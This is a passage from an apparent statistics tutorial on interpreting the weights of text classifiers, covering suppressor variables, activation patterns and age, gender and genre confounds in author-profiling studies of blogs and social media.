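Gender is a suppressor here because it is related to writing style but not to age. If the men in the collection were older than the women, gender would be related to both and would be a confound. A researcher who selects blogs so that men and women are equally old removes the confounding, but gender still affects how people write. Words that mark gender can therefore keep their weights even in a perfectly balanced collection.

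### How a weight gets the wrong sign

Words in real texts are rarely quite unrelated to the label, but a weak positive association can also turn into a negative weight. Nickerson and Brown give the formula for a linear regression with two features, all variables having a standard deviation of 1. If the features have correlations *r*₁ and *r*₂ with the label, and *r*₁₂ with each other, the weight of the second feature is

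(*r*₂ − *r*₁*r*₁₂) / (1 − *r*₁₂²)

Suppose the features are "exhausted" and "sleepy" and the label is depression. "Exhausted" has a correlation of 0.44 with depression and 0.60 with "sleepy". The table uses Nickerson and Brown's numbers to show how the weights depend on the correlation between "sleepy" and depression.

| Correlation of "sleepy" with depression | Weight of "exhausted" | Weight of "sleepy" |
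|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.10 |
| 0.10 | 0.59 | −0.26 |
| 0.00 | 0.69 | −0.41 |
| −0.20 | 0.88 | −0.73 |

When the correlation between "sleepy" and depression is 0.33, the two words are partly redundant, so both weights are smaller than the words' correlations with depression. Nickerson and Brown call this the most common situation. When the correlation is 0.10, people with depression write "sleepy" slightly more often than others, but its weight is negative. The weaker word's weight changes sign when the correlation between the two words is greater than the weaker word's correlation with the label divided by the stronger word's. Here that ratio is 0.10/0.44, or 0.23, and the correlation between the two words is 0.60.

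A phrase can have a negative weight even though it is more common in the texts of interest than elsewhere, because the weight may only offset the large positive weight of a related phrase. Miratrix and Ackerman, in their work on summarising texts by their most predictive phrases, therefore warn against describing a phrase with a negative weight as conspicuous by its absence. It would be correct to say that the phrase is rarer than one would expect from how often the related phrase occurs, but they note that this is hard to communicate. One solution they offer is to allow only positive weights.

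This can happen even when the features are not highly correlated. *The Holistic Storage of Verb+Up Phrases in Text-based and Audio-based Language Models* (2026) applies the same condition to models that include a phrase's frequency and its predictability. The variance inflation factor, a standard measure of overlap between features, was only 1.10, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.3. The paper adds that meeting the condition only indicates a risk. If the weaker feature's own association is too close to zero to measure, there may be no real effect for the other feature to suppress.

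Nickerson and Brown also show that the reversal in Simpson's paradox is mathematically the same as the change of sign between "sleepy" on its own and "sleepy" next to "exhausted". A researcher therefore cannot decide from the numbers alone which of two associations to believe. Holding kidney-stone size fixed makes sense because surgeons chose the operation partly by the size of the stone. Whether it makes sense to hold "exhausted" fixed depends on what the researcher wants to know about "sleepy". Text classifiers often have thousands of features, but Nickerson and Brown note that suppression among more than two is more complicated and that statisticians have not studied it much.

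### Activation patterns

To find out which channels carry the signal, Haufe and colleagues propose converting the weights of a linear model into an activation pattern, which describes how each feature varies with the model's output. Let *s* be the score of a text, the weighted sum of its features. The method writes each feature *x*ⱼ as a multiple of the score plus a remainder:

*x*ⱼ = *a*ⱼ*s* + remainder

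The multiplier *a*ⱼ has to account for everything in the feature that varies with the score, so the remainder must be uncorrelated with the score. Taking the covariance of both sides with *s* gives Cov(*x*ⱼ, *s*) = *a*ⱼVar(*s*), and therefore

*a*ⱼ = Cov(*x*ⱼ, *s*) / Var(*s*)

The numbers *a*₁, *a*₂ and so on make up the activation pattern. Because the score is a weighted sum, the covariance in the formula is also a weighted sum:

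Cov(*x*ⱼ, *s*) = *w*₁Cov(*x*ⱼ, *x*₁) + *w*₂Cov(*x*ⱼ, *x*₂) + …

A feature's value in the pattern therefore depends on its own weight and the weights of all the features that vary with it. If the features are uncorrelated and have equal variances, the pattern is proportional to the weights. Otherwise the pattern and the weights can be very different.

In the example with weights [1, 2], *x*₁ has a variance of 3.27 over both classes together, because the difference between the class averages adds 2.25 to the variance of 1.02 within each class (assuming that the classes are equally large). The variance of *x*₂ is still 0.15 and the covariance is still −0.30. The covariances with the score are

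Cov(*x*₁, *s*) = 1 × 3.27 + 2 × (−0.30) = 2.67

Cov(*x*₂, *s*) = 1 × (−0.30) + 2 × 0.15 = 0

The variance of the score is 1 × 2.67 + 2 × 0 = 2.67, so the activation pattern is [1, 0], with zero for the uninformative channel. "Male" also gets zero in the age model. The model's output is the person's age, and since the men and women are equally old, "male" has no covariance with it.

Haufe and colleagues also tested the method on 100 simulated datasets with 64 channels arranged in a square. The signal appeared in two corners, and a much stronger source of noise appeared in one of those corners and in a third. Logistic regression gave large weights to the third corner, which had no signal. These weights were stable across datasets, so a significance test would not have revealed the problem. The correlation between the weights and the true locations of the signal was 0.44 without a penalty, 0.65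 with an L1 penalty and 0.76 with an L2 penalty. Converting the weights to activation patterns raised it to at least 0.96.

The method depends on the quality of the classifier. If the score contains much leftover noise, features that carry only that noise will show up in the pattern. Haufe and colleagues therefore recommend checking accuracy on new data before interpreting a pattern. Like weights, patterns depend on units, so a common word can have a larger value than a rare one simply because its count varies more. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) adapts the idea to non-linear models by converting a linear approximation of the model around a single input.

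### Confounds in activation patterns

An activation pattern does not remove confounds. In the collection where younger bloggers are more often women, the word that 30% of women and 10% of men use appears in a larger share of younger people's blogs. Any classifier that predicts age reasonably well there will tend to give higher scores for "young" to blogs that contain the word, so the word has a positive value in the pattern, although age makes no difference to its use within either gender.

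The activation pattern can reintroduce a confound that the model has controlled for. If a linear regression includes both the word and a feature for "woman", the word's weight is correctly zero and the weight of "woman" is 0.20. Women's scores are then 0.20 higher than men's, and their probability of using the word is also 0.20 higher, so the word's value in the activation pattern is 0.20/0.20 = 1. A researcher who wants to know whether younger people use the word more than older people of the same gender should use the weight here, not the pattern.

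The pattern can also miss a real difference. The word that older people use more within each gender appears in 20% of blogs in each age group, so its pattern value is zero. In a linear regression that includes gender, its weight is about 0.06 towards "older", which correctly reflects the difference within each gender. When a word has a weight but no raw association, the weight may therefore reflect a real difference and not just cancel noise.

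All this follows from a result that Haufe and colleagues derive. For linear regression without a penalty, the activation pattern is proportional to the covariance between each feature and the label. For linear discriminant analysis, a closely related classifier, it is proportional to the difference between the two class averages. With word counts, this is the difference in how often the two groups use each word, which a researcher can calculate without training a classifier. Penalties change the pattern somewhat, but the pattern still describes raw associations much more closely than adjusted ones.

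Haufe and colleagues point out that a pattern will also highlight channels that reflect other brain processes, if those processes are correlated with the one under study. They do not regard this as an error, because the association is real. They add that data analysis cannot distinguish a natural correlation between two processes from one that a badly designed experiment created.

Mauri, Cerri and colleagues (2023), in *A Lightweight Generative Model for Interpretable Subject-level Prediction*, show how a confound can distort a map of a disease's effects on the brain. They compared scans of 100 people with Alzheimer's disease, whose average age was 77, with scans of 336 healthy people, whose average age was 44. They directly modelled how the disease changes each part of the scan, rather than converting a classifier's weights, and used this model to make predictions. When the model included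 age, the map highlighted shrinkage of the hippocampus, a region important for memory. When they left age out, the map mostly showed the effects of ageing. Accuracy fell only from 0.881 to 0.874, so checking it would hardly have revealed that the map was wrong.

Mauri and colleagues also criticise activation patterns as explanations of a model. In their tests, accurate models had the same pattern whichever parts of the image they used. This is a serious objection for anyone who wants to know how the classifier itself works.

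### How often suppressors get large weights

Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda (2018), in *Interpreting weight maps in terms of cognitive or clinical neuroscience*, argue that the problem with weights is less serious than Haufe and colleagues' examples suggest, because those examples have a weak signal and a lot of noise. To test this, they used a recording from electrodes in the brain of a resting patient with epilepsy. They divided the recording into trials, labelled each trial A or B at random, and added an artificial signal to some channels in the A trials. This gave them real noise and a signal whose channels they knew. They varied the signal's strength from 1 to 8 times the level of the noise, and the number of channels that carried it from 2 to all 38.

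Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda trained two kinds of linear classifier, a support vector machine and a sparse method that groups the features by channel. Both gave weight to channels without the signal, mainly when the signal was weak, though the sparse method did so less often. These channels seldom ranked among the top ten, especially when the signal was strong and many channels carried it. Testing each channel separately also produced false positives, but it did so when the signal was strong. The researchers conclude that weights can sometimes be trusted to show where the signal is, but that it is hard to know whether a real dataset is one of those cases.

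Their result probably carries over to text when many words are strongly linked to the label. In a classifier that separates recipes from football reports, "oven" and "goalkeeper" are likely to get larger weights than any suppressor. Age, gender and depression are harder to predict from a single word, because most of the variation in a word's use comes from the topic, the occasion and the writer's habits. Predicting them is more like the weak-signal cases, where Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda did find false positives.

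Text also has many more features that share the same noise. A blog post about a football match contains dozens of words because of its topic, and a word that reflects only the topic could help to remove this noise from all of them. Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda chose the channels for the signal without regard to their position, and they note that they did not vary the correlation between channels. They also averaged the weights within each channel, which improved the match with the true signal, but there is no equally obvious way to group individual words.

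The simulation does not show how confounds affect weights. The researchers assigned the labels at random, so nothing about the patient or the recording could be systematically related to them. A confounded word can easily get a large weight, as "spielberg" did in the film reviews.

A direct test for text would need a collection in which the informative words are known in advance. Haufe and colleagues mention one, a gender-balanced set of texts for measuring how well an explanation method performs. With ordinary texts, researchers can at least compare how often each highly weighted word occurs in the two groups. If the rates are about equal, the word may be a suppressor, or a confound may be hiding a real difference. When the suspected confound is gender, comparing the rates separately for women and men can help distinguish these cases.

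## Age and gender in the same words

Many words that younger people write more often than older people are also words that women write more often than men. Argamon, Koppel and colleagues found this overlap in a gender-balanced collection of blogs (*Mining the Blogosphere*, 2007). Without the balancing, a classifier could have produced much the same word lists even if age had no effect on how people wrote.

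### Nineteen thousand blogs

In August 2004, Argamon and colleagues collected all the blogs on one website that had at least 500 words and gave the author's age and gender. They set aside a random tenth for choosing words, which left 46,947 blogs. More than 60% of the bloggers aged 17 or under were female, and more than 60% of the older ones were male.

To break this link, they randomly deleted blogs by the more numerous gender in each age group until both genders had the same number of blogs. They also left out people aged 18 to 22 and 28 to 32, since a blog can span several years and its author may have moved from one group to the next. The final corpus had 19,320 blogs: 8,240 by people aged 13 to 17, 8,086 by people aged 23 to 27, and 2,994 by people aged 33 to 47. The blogs averaged about 7,300 words.

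A version of logistic regression chose the right age group for 77.4% of the blogs, whereas guessing "teenager" every time would have been right for 43%. It distinguished teenagers from the oldest group with over 96% accuracy. It predicted gender with 79.3% accuracy, and a second algorithm reached 80.5%.

The researchers also sorted common content words into twenty groups, based on which words tend to occur in the same blogs. Men and older bloggers used more articles and prepositions, and more words about religion, politics, business and the internet. Women and younger bloggers used more pronouns, conjunctions, auxiliary verbs and swear words, and more words about conversation, home life, fun and romance. Of the 17 word groups and parts of speech with a clear link to age, 14 fit this pattern. The exceptions were family words, which older bloggers and women used more, music words, which younger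 bloggers and men used more, and school words, which younger bloggers used more, with no difference between women and men.

Individual words fit the pattern even better. Argamon and colleagues took the 316 words that were among both the thousand most informative about age and the thousand most informative about gender. For each word, they compared men's rate of use with women's, and the oldest group's rate with the teenagers'. Every word except "husband" was more common either among men and older people or among women and teenagers. The correlation between the two comparisons, on a log scale, was 0.71, so the size of a word's gender difference accounts for only about half (0.71²) of the variation in its age difference, even though the directions nearly always agree.

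### What an unbalanced corpus would have shown

The full collection had about the same 60–40 skew as the invented blogs. In those blogs, a word got a weight of about 0.25 towards "young" only because women used it more than men. For the same reason, a word that men use more gets a weight towards "older". An unbalanced corpus would therefore have tended to produce the pattern that Argamon and colleagues report, whether or not it was real.

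A gender classifier would have had the opposite problem. Suppose that 50% of teenagers and 10% of adults write "school", regardless of gender. With the same 60–40 skew, 34% of the women and 26% of the men write it, because more of the women are teenagers. The word would get a weight of about 0.38 towards "female".

Other websites have had a similar skew. *Predicting Age and Gender in Online Social Networks* (Peersman, Daelemans and Van Vaerenbergh, 2011) describes a classifier trained to tell posts by people under 16 from posts by people aged 25 or over. The posts came from Netlog, a Belgian social network, where 62% of the teenage authors were female and 61% of those in their twenties were male. Balancing the posts by gender as well as age raised the accuracy only from 88.2% to 88.8%, so a researcher who looked only at accuracy would have had little reason to balance by gender.

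The 316 words in the blog study may also have been chosen from unbalanced data. Argamon and colleagues chose them using a tenth of the blogs, which they set aside before balancing the rest, and they do not mention balancing that tenth separately. Suppose two words each differ by 10 percentage points between young and old and between women and men. One is more common among women and the young, the other among women and the old. In a sample with the 60–40 skew, both differences grow to 12 points for the first word and shrink to 8 for the second. A list of the most informative words would therefore favour words like the first, and might leave out some that, like "husband", break the pattern. However, the results for word groups do not depend on this selection, and they show mostly the same overlap.

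### Inner and outer focus

Argamon and colleagues propose that a single difference explains both patterns. They suggest that younger people and women write more about their inner and personal lives than older people and men, who write more about the outside world. In support, they point out that the grammatical differences between men's and women's blogs match those they had earlier found in published fiction and non-fiction, so the differences are not peculiar to blogging.

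However, they inferred the writers' focus from the same words it is supposed to explain. They did not, for example, ask readers to rate how personal each blog was and check whether the ratings accounted for the differences. It is also hard to say in advance which words should count as inner. Religion is on the outer side in their results, although faith is very personal for many people.

Data from Facebook only partly fit the proposal. *Personality, Gender, and Age in the Language of Social Media* (2013) analysed the posts of about 75,000 volunteers, adjusting for age when looking at gender. Men and older people again used more articles, but men and younger people used more angry words. Men also swore more than women, whereas in the blogs women used more words from the "swearing" group. That group also includes "hate", "stupid" and "crazy", which may explain some of the disagreement.

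Some pronouns are harder to fit on a single inner-outer scale because they mark both women and older people. *Sex, age, and pronouns on Facebook*, a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, breaks down data from the same project by age and gender. "I" and "me" fit the scale, since women use them more at every age and both genders use them less as they get older. But women also use "she" and "her" more than men, and their use of these words rises until about the age of 40.

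Some of the overlap may instead come from changes in the language. Language Log's *Why definiteness is decreasing, part 2* notes that women generally lead language change. If a word is going out of use and women drop it first, at any given time it will be rarer among women than men and among the young than the old. "The" may be such a word. According to Language Log's *The case of the disappearing determiners*, it fell from 5.62% of the words in a large American corpus in 1990–1994 to 5.18% in 2010–2015. The table gives its share of all words in the Fisher corpus, a collection of American telephone conversations.

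| | Under 28 | 28 to 40 | Over 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 2.53% | 2.72% | 2.97% |
| Women | 2.31% | 2.49% | 2.62% |

Older people may use "the" more than younger people because the language is changing or because people use "the" more as they age. Language Log's *Why definiteness is decreasing, part 3* leaves the question open and allows that both may be true. Language change would not explain other age differences, such as teenagers writing more about school.

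A third candidate is formality. "The" makes up 6.42% of the words in American academic writing but only 2.47% in the telephone calls. If men and older people write more formally on average, both groups will use more articles and prepositions, whatever they focus on. But formality is an unreliable guide to an individual's age. Nguyen's age model estimated that a 19-year-old user of the breast cancer forum was 35, an error the researchers attribute partly to the formal style of the posts. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six recent language models and found that three did no better than chance and that several made a similar mistake, treating a text's formality as a sign of who wrote it.

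Inner and outer focus therefore reasonably describes much of the overlap in the blogs, but there is little evidence that it causes it. The overlap could also arise partly because some groups prefer certain kinds of blog.

Argamon and colleagues warn that their study cannot separate age from generation. A 15-year-old blogger in 2004 was born around 1989 and a 40-year-old around 1964, and the data cannot show whether the younger one would write like the older one by 2029. They add that people over 30 who had blogs in 2004 may have been unusual for their age, as early adopters of a new technology. Collecting data over a short period makes age and generation harder to separate, because everyone of a given age was then born at about the same time. Nguyen and colleagues, however, suggest that generational effects are less likely in their own data because all of it dates from 2002 to 2011. Separating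 age from generation would require writing by people of the same age from different decades, or by the same people over many years.

### "Male" as a sign of youth

Nguyen and colleagues gave their model both the text and the writer's gender, coded as 1 for men and 0 for women. In the model they trained on blogs, telephone conversations and forum posts together, "male" has a weight of −0.539. Among the features shared by all three collections, only "like" is a stronger sign of youth.

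The researchers attribute this weight to men "sounding older" than they are. The figures for "the", which come from the same corpus of telephone conversations that Nguyen and colleagues used, show how that could happen. Women over 40 say "the" less often than men aged 28 to 40. A model that predicted age from this word alone would tend to overestimate men's ages and underestimate women's, and a negative weight on "male" would correct the error. "Male" would then be a suppressor, as it was in the invented model with the style score.

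The forum could also produce a negative weight. Its users were older than the bloggers and telephone speakers, and Nguyen and colleagues assumed they were all women because their gender was unknown. The training data consisted of 9,660 documents from blogs, 5,957 from telephone speakers and 2,330 from the forum, with about equal numbers of women and men in the first two. Suppose the average ages were 22, 36 and 46 respectively, and women and men had the same average age within the blogs and within the telephone calls. The ages for the blogs and the forum are close to the constants in their separate models (22.45 and 46.11). The age for the telephone calls fits the speakers in *"Dyadosyncrasy", Idiosyncrasy and Demographic Factors in Turn-Taking* (2025), about half of whom were under 35.

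The average age in the combined data would then be 31.6 for women and 27.3 for men. "Male" would help to predict age even if men did not sound older, because it would indicate that the text did not come from the forum. The collection would be the confound, and gender would be a proxy for it.

It is unclear how much of the weight this explains. The model had other ways to recognise forum posts, since each feature could have an extra weight for each collection. Determiners, the word class that includes "the" and "a", had an extra weight of 0.713 in the forum. Nearly every text contains them, so this weight would raise the predicted age of almost all forum users. But the model had only one constant for all three collections, and the L1 penalty discouraged additional weights, so the weight for "male" may still account for part of the age gap.

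A model trained only on the blogs could test the researchers' explanation, because the blogs have equal numbers of women and men in each age group. A clearly negative weight on "male" in that model would support the explanation. The researchers trained such a model, but the weights they list come from the joint model. Another option would be to refit the joint model with an unpenalised constant for each collection and see whether the weight of "male" moves towards zero. A more direct test would leave gender out of the blog model and compare its errors for women and men of the same age. If men sound older, the model should overestimate their ages relative to women's.

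A model like this one probably does predict older ages for men than for women, because the words that mark men in the balanced blogs closely match those that mark older people. But −0.539 is not a good measure of the size of that difference.

### An interaction that cancels out

Most of the words discussed so far are linked to age in the same direction for women and men. If the directions differ, the two links can cancel out, as they could for "tired" and depression. The table shows the percentage of people who use an invented word, in a corpus with four groups of equal size.

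| | Women | Men | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young | 30 | 10 | 20 |
| Older | 10 | 30 | 20 |
| All ages | 20 | 20 | 20 |

The log-odds are −0.85 for a rate of 30% and −2.20 for a rate of 10%, a difference of 1.35. A classifier trained only on women gives the word a weight of 1.35 towards "young", and one trained only on men gives it the same weight towards "older". Both are large compared with the 0.25 from the skewed collection. But a classifier trained on everyone gives the word a weight of zero, because 20% of people in each age group use it. Adding gender as a feature does not help, because the word has only one weight for both genders.

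The word would also get a weight of zero in a gender classifier. It could not have been among Argamon and colleagues' 316 words, because they selected words that were informative on their own. Their result is therefore weak evidence about how common such interactions are.

In a sample with unequal numbers of men and women, the word might seem to mark either age group. If 60% of the people in each age group are women, 22% of the young and 18% of the old use the word, and it gets a weight of 0.25 towards "young". If 60% are men, the weight is 0.25 towards "older". Two researchers could therefore publish opposite findings without making a calculation error, even though age and gender are unrelated in both their samples. To detect the problem, they need to compare all four rates or give the model a separate feature for the word in women's texts.

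### "Husband" and "wife"

Exact cancellation must be rare, but the link between a word and age can easily be stronger for one gender than the other. "Husband" and "wife" are likely examples. In *Automatically Profiling the Author of an Anonymous Text*, Argamon, Koppel and colleagues list both among the five content words that best identify the oldest group in the same corpus. In Nguyen and colleagues' model, the extra weights of the two words in blogs are almost equal, at 0.142 for "wife" and 0.137 for "husband". A reader could conclude that the use of these words changes with age in much the same way for everybody.

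In the Facebook study, however, "husband" was associated with women and "my wife" with men, even after adjustment for age. Older people use both words more, but only "wife" is also more common among men, which is why "husband" was an exception in the blogs and "wife" was not.

Most married women have a husband and most married men have a wife, so "husband" probably becomes much more common with age among women and only a little more common among men. Suppose that 4% of teenagers of either gender use the word, compared with 44% of older women and 12% of older men. Its weight towards "older" is then 2.94 among women and 1.19 among men. In a balanced corpus of both genders, with the word as the only feature, its weight is 2.23, which is too low for women and too high for men. "Wife" would have the opposite problem. Merging the two words into one feature for spouses might remove most of the interaction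 between age and gender, because the change with age is presumably in whether people are married.

Some of it would probably remain. The Facebook study found that men put "my" before "wife" or "girlfriend" more often than women put it before "husband" or "boyfriend", partly because men wrote less about other people's partners. A woman's use of "husband" is therefore weaker evidence that she has one than a man's use of "wife" is that he has one. The choice of age groups matters too. *Computational Sociolinguistics* (2015), a survey of the field, notes that the age considered appropriate for marriage often differs between women and men. If women marry earlier, "husband" will distinguish women in their twenties from teenagers better than "wife" does for men.

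Researchers often combine such words into a single family or kinship category, which can hide the difference. Earlier studies classified kinship terms as female, but *Gender identity and lexical variation in social media* (2012) found that some were associated with women and others with men on Twitter.

Readers can get the real figures for "husband" and "wife" by counting the words in the blogs that Argamon and colleagues studied. The texts are available for non-commercial research on the web page *The Blog Authorship Corpus*.

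### Looking for interactions in real data

*Computational Sociolinguistics* states that age and gender are known to interact strongly, but much of the survey's evidence concerns words that mark both men and older people, or uneven numbers of women and men in different age groups. Only one of its observations describes a true interaction, which is that differences between women and men may be larger among young people and fade later in life.

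The gap between men and women in how often they say "the" on the telephone does not fade in this way. It is 0.22 percentage points among people under 28 and 0.35 among people over 40. Age and gender interact only mildly, if at all, since both genders use the word more with age.

The Facebook pronouns are clearer examples. Women write "she" and "her" more often as they approach 40, whereas men's use stays low at all ages. A model with one weight for "she" could treat the word as a sign of age in men's posts too, where it is not. Women's and men's use of "you" falls together until about age 30, then rises, faster for women. A researcher would therefore find almost no gender difference in "you" among people under 30, but a substantial one in an older group.

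Studies of non-standard spelling have produced conflicting results on whether gender differences vary with age. Peersman, Daelemans and colleagues (2016), in *The Effects of Age, Gender and Region on Non-standard Linguistic Variation*, describe earlier research on blogs in which teenage girls used more non-dictionary words than teenage boys, while older groups showed no significant gender difference. They tested for a similar interaction in 7,952 Netlog posts, each by a different person and balanced by gender, region and year of age from 13 to 49. Chat spellings, such as "w8" for the Dutch word for "wait", were most common at 15. In the region of Brabant, their estimated probability was 0.19 at 15 and 0.05 at 28. The researchers found no significant interaction between age and gender for chat spellings (*p* = 0.19) or regional words (*p* = 0.06).

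Because of the balancing, uneven numbers of women and men cannot explain this result. But the posts averaged only 16 words, and the result for regional words was close to the usual threshold of 0.05, so a modest interaction could have gone undetected. The test also treated all chat spellings as one category, so if girls preferred some abbreviations and boys others, the differences could cancel in the total.

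Listing the typical words of each group can suggest an interaction between age and gender, but it doesn't establish one. *Understanding the expression of loneliness on Twitter across age groups and genders* (2022) lists typical words this way. Words about leisure were typical of men aged 30 to 65, while words about hearing were typical of women that age. Words about anxiety were typical of both men and women aged 23 to 29. The lists suggest that leisure words mark older age only among men, but a category with nearly the same rates in both genders can narrowly make one list and miss the other. To show an interaction, a researcher has to compare the age difference among men with the age difference among women and check that the gap between them is larger than chance would produce.

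## Checking for other confounds: genre and topic

Argamon and colleagues balanced their blogs by age and gender, but not by genre. If women and teenagers keep more diaries, while men and older people write more political commentary, words typical of diaries will predict both female and young bloggers, even with equal numbers of women and men in each age group. Genre and topic are harder to check than age and gender when bloggers state their age and gender on their profiles, because usually nobody has recorded the genre or topic.

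A researcher can look for confounds of this kind in four steps:

1. List the variables that could be related to both the texts and the label.
2. Try to predict each of them from the texts, and from the classifier's own score.
3. Refit the classifier within each level of the confound, for example on diaries only, and compare the weights.
4. Test the classifier on a collection in which the confound has a different distribution.

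### Listing the candidates

The list of possible confounds has to come from knowledge of how people produced the texts, because a classifier's weights do not show which variables are missing from the model. Koolen and van Cranenburgh (*These are not the Stereotypes You are Looking For*) name a text's domain, genre and target audience as possible confounds for classifiers that infer an author's gender.

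Genre is clearly a confounder to check for in blogs. Herring and Paolillo (2006), in *Gender and genre variation in weblogs*, describe earlier work on 357 randomly chosen blogs. More women than men wrote personal journals, and men wrote almost all of the "filters", which comment on news and other outside events. They also describe a study of comments on twenty popular blogs, which found that women's comments were more expressive and men's more assertive. But the women's blogs were mostly diaries and the men's mostly political, so either gender or genre could explain the difference.

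A list can never be complete, and a variable that passes every check says nothing about the ones left out.

### Predicting the confound

If one classifier can predict a variable from the texts, another classifier trained on the same texts could be using that variable. For *A Computational Framework for Interpretable Text-Based Personality Assessment from Social Media*, Gjurković (2025) collected Reddit comments by people who had posted their personality test results. Models predicted the writers' gender with over 90% accuracy and their age with a correlation of up to 0.7, but the correlations for personality traits were only 0.2 to 0.4. The comments therefore contain much clearer evidence of gender than of a trait such as openness to experience. If all the very open users were men, a model could appear to detect openness by relying on words about sports and cars.

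High accuracy at this step shows only that the information is available. To find out whether the classifier uses it, the researcher has to look at the classifier's scores. For a depression classifier and gender, for example, the researcher has to compare women and men with the same diagnosis, because if more of the women are depressed, even a perfect classifier would give women higher scores on average. If depressed women score higher than depressed men, and healthy women higher than healthy men, the scores contain information about gender that the diagnosis does not explain.

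Spisak (2022), in *Statistical quantification of confounding bias in machine learning models*, turned this comparison into a formal test, the partial confounder test. Its null hypothesis is that the predictions are independent of the confound among people with the same label. Applied to models trained on brain scans of 1,865 people, the test revealed previously unreported confounds and showed that standard methods of removing confounds sometimes fail. *Can we predict sleep health based on brain features* explains that the companion full confounder test has the opposite null hypothesis, that the confound drives the model entirely, so a low *p*-value in that test is evidence that the model does not rely on the confound alone.

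A low *p*-value in the partial test can occur even when the classifier is not confounded. If the depressed women in the collection are more severely ill than the depressed men, a classifier that responds only to depression will still give the women higher scores. With enough texts, the test will also detect differences too small to matter.

Passing the test doesn't show that the individual weights are free of confounding either. The invented age model that subtracts five years for men predicts everyone's age exactly, so its predictions are independent of gender among people of the same age, even though "male" has a weight of −5.

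Predicting the label from the confound alone is also useful. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) did this for a language model, Claude Opus 5.5, that identifies who wrote unsigned papers, using 34 recent papers on computational linguistics. Given five topic keywords and asked who works on the subject, the model named an author of 12% of the papers. This rose to 53% with the title and abstract, and to 76% when the model was given the full text and asked who wrote it. Knowing the topic is evidently a large part of the task. The 23-point gain from the full text may come from style, but a full paper also describes its topic in more detail than an abstract does.

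### Refitting within each genre

Suppose women wrote 70 diaries and 30 commentaries, men wrote 30 diaries and 70 commentaries, and a certain word appears in 60% of diaries and 20% of commentaries, whoever wrote them. The word then appears in 48% of the women's texts and 32% of the men's, and a gender classifier with no other features gives it a weight of 0.67 towards "woman". The weight falls to zero when the classifier is refitted on the diaries alone or on the commentaries alone. If it had stayed near 0.67 in both genres, genre could not have been the explanation. If it had been large in one genre and small in the other, there would be an interaction, meaning that the word's link to gender depends on genre.

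With real data, weights can also shrink because each genre contains only some of the texts, and a penalty on large weights usually has more influence when there are fewer texts to fit. A fair comparison would therefore also refit the classifier on random subsets of the same size as each genre.

Herring and Paolillo did a version of this check for the words behind the Gender Genie, a website that guessed whether a man or a woman had written a text. The site used an algorithm that Argamon, Koppel and others had developed on texts from the British National Corpus. The algorithm classified about 80% of those texts correctly when fiction and non-fiction had separate models, but it was much less accurate when it ignored genre. Herring and Paolillo suspected that the division into fiction and non-fiction was too coarse.

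They collected 127 entries (35,721 words) from 44 blogs, with roughly equal numbers of diary and filter entries by women and by men. Where possible, they took entries of both genres from the same blog. They then counted six groups of pronouns supposedly typical of women ("I", "we", "you", "she", "he" and "they", with their other forms) and six groups of words supposedly typical of men ("the", "a", "its", demonstratives, numbers and quantifiers). They predicted how often each word occurs from the writer's gender and the entry's genre, which answers the same question as refitting a gender classifier in each genre.

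Gender had no significant main effect on either set. Diaries had more of the "female" words and filters more of the "male" ones. The evidence for a genre effect is stronger for the pronouns (*p* = 0.001) than for the other set (*p* = 0.051 in the final model, just above the usual threshold).

The results for single words are more mixed. Women used "we", "he" and quantifiers more than men, while men used "you" and numbers more. The differences for "we", "he" and numbers were as expected, but those for "you" and quantifiers were the opposite of what was expected. In the model, the six gender estimates for the pronouns average almost exactly zero because the positive ones for "we" and "he" offset the negative one for "you". The absence of a main effect therefore doesn't mean that women and men used each pronoun equally often.

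The words in the "female" set also differ in how common they are in each genre. The set's link to diaries comes from "I" and "we", as one would expect of people writing about their own lives. "She", "he" and "they" were more common in filters.

Herring and Paolillo also pasted 66 of the entries into the Gender Genie, which guessed the writer's gender correctly for 45.5% of them, slightly worse than chance. When they treated "female" as a guess of "diary" and "male" as a guess of "filter", it was right for 40 of the 66 (61%). Coin tosses would do at least that well about one time in eighteen, so this test is only weak evidence that the site detects genre. It is better evidence that the site's weights don't detect gender reliably once genre is balanced.

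The entries came from only 44 bloggers, so the sample is smaller than the word count suggests. The model has no term for the individual blogger, so one man's fondness for "you" can look like a habit of men in general. The study also covers only twelve groups of common words, a small part of what a text classifier uses. Men and women writing in the same genre could still differ in their use of other words, or in how polite or assertive they are, and Herring and Paolillo expect some such differences.

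If gender influences whether people keep a diary or comment on the news, genre is a mediator, and holding it fixed removes part of the difference between women's and men's writing. Herring and Paolillo accept that the language of women's and men's blogs will often differ in practice, because the genres are so unevenly divided between them. Researchers who want to describe what women and men publish should therefore not control for genre, but they have to control for it to claim that women write "I" more often than men in the same kind of text, and in these blogs the difference disappears when they do.

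An experiment can assign writers their topics. Herring and Paolillo cite one by Janssen and Murachver (2004), who asked students to write about either emotional matters or politics. The topic affected the students' language more than any other factor the researchers examined. This supports the view that many "gendered" words come from what people are writing about, though it cannot explain why women and men choose different topics when given the choice.

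### Testing on another collection

Held-out texts share the confounds of the training texts, but texts from a different collection may not. Chen, Roth and Falenska (2024), in *What Can Go Wrong in Authorship Profiling*, trained classifiers to predict gender and age from three datasets: online conversations in English, similar conversations in Spanish, and the blogs that Argamon and colleagues had studied. They balanced all three by gender, so guessing would be right half the time. The table shows the accuracy of two of their seven gender classifiers on the English data. RoBERTa is a neural language model.

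| Trained on | Tested on | Logistic regression | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blogs | Blogs | 76% | 79% |
| Blogs | Conversations | 51% | 55% |
| Conversations | Conversations | 60% | 64% |
| Conversations | Blogs | 57% | 69% |

A logistic regression trained on blogs has learned almost nothing that helps it classify conversations. Its largest weights reflect how women and men wrote on one blogging site in 2004, which is not enough to conclude how they write in general.

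For age, with three groups to choose from, accuracy was 43–76% within the English collections and fell to 31–50% across them. Chen and colleagues conclude that few age models did better than always guessing the largest group, although the baselines they report for the two sets of tests are inconsistent.

They also tested which stylistic features were related to gender in each dataset. Of the grammatical features, only auxiliary verbs and named entities (names of people, places and organisations) were significantly linked to gender in both English collections. Adjectives were more typical of women in the English conversations and of men in the Spanish ones.

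Topic probably explains some of this. Chen and colleagues sorted the English conversations into 100 topics and found that RoBERTa was more likely to misclassify men as women when they wrote about shoes, handbags or furniture, and women as men when they wrote about games.

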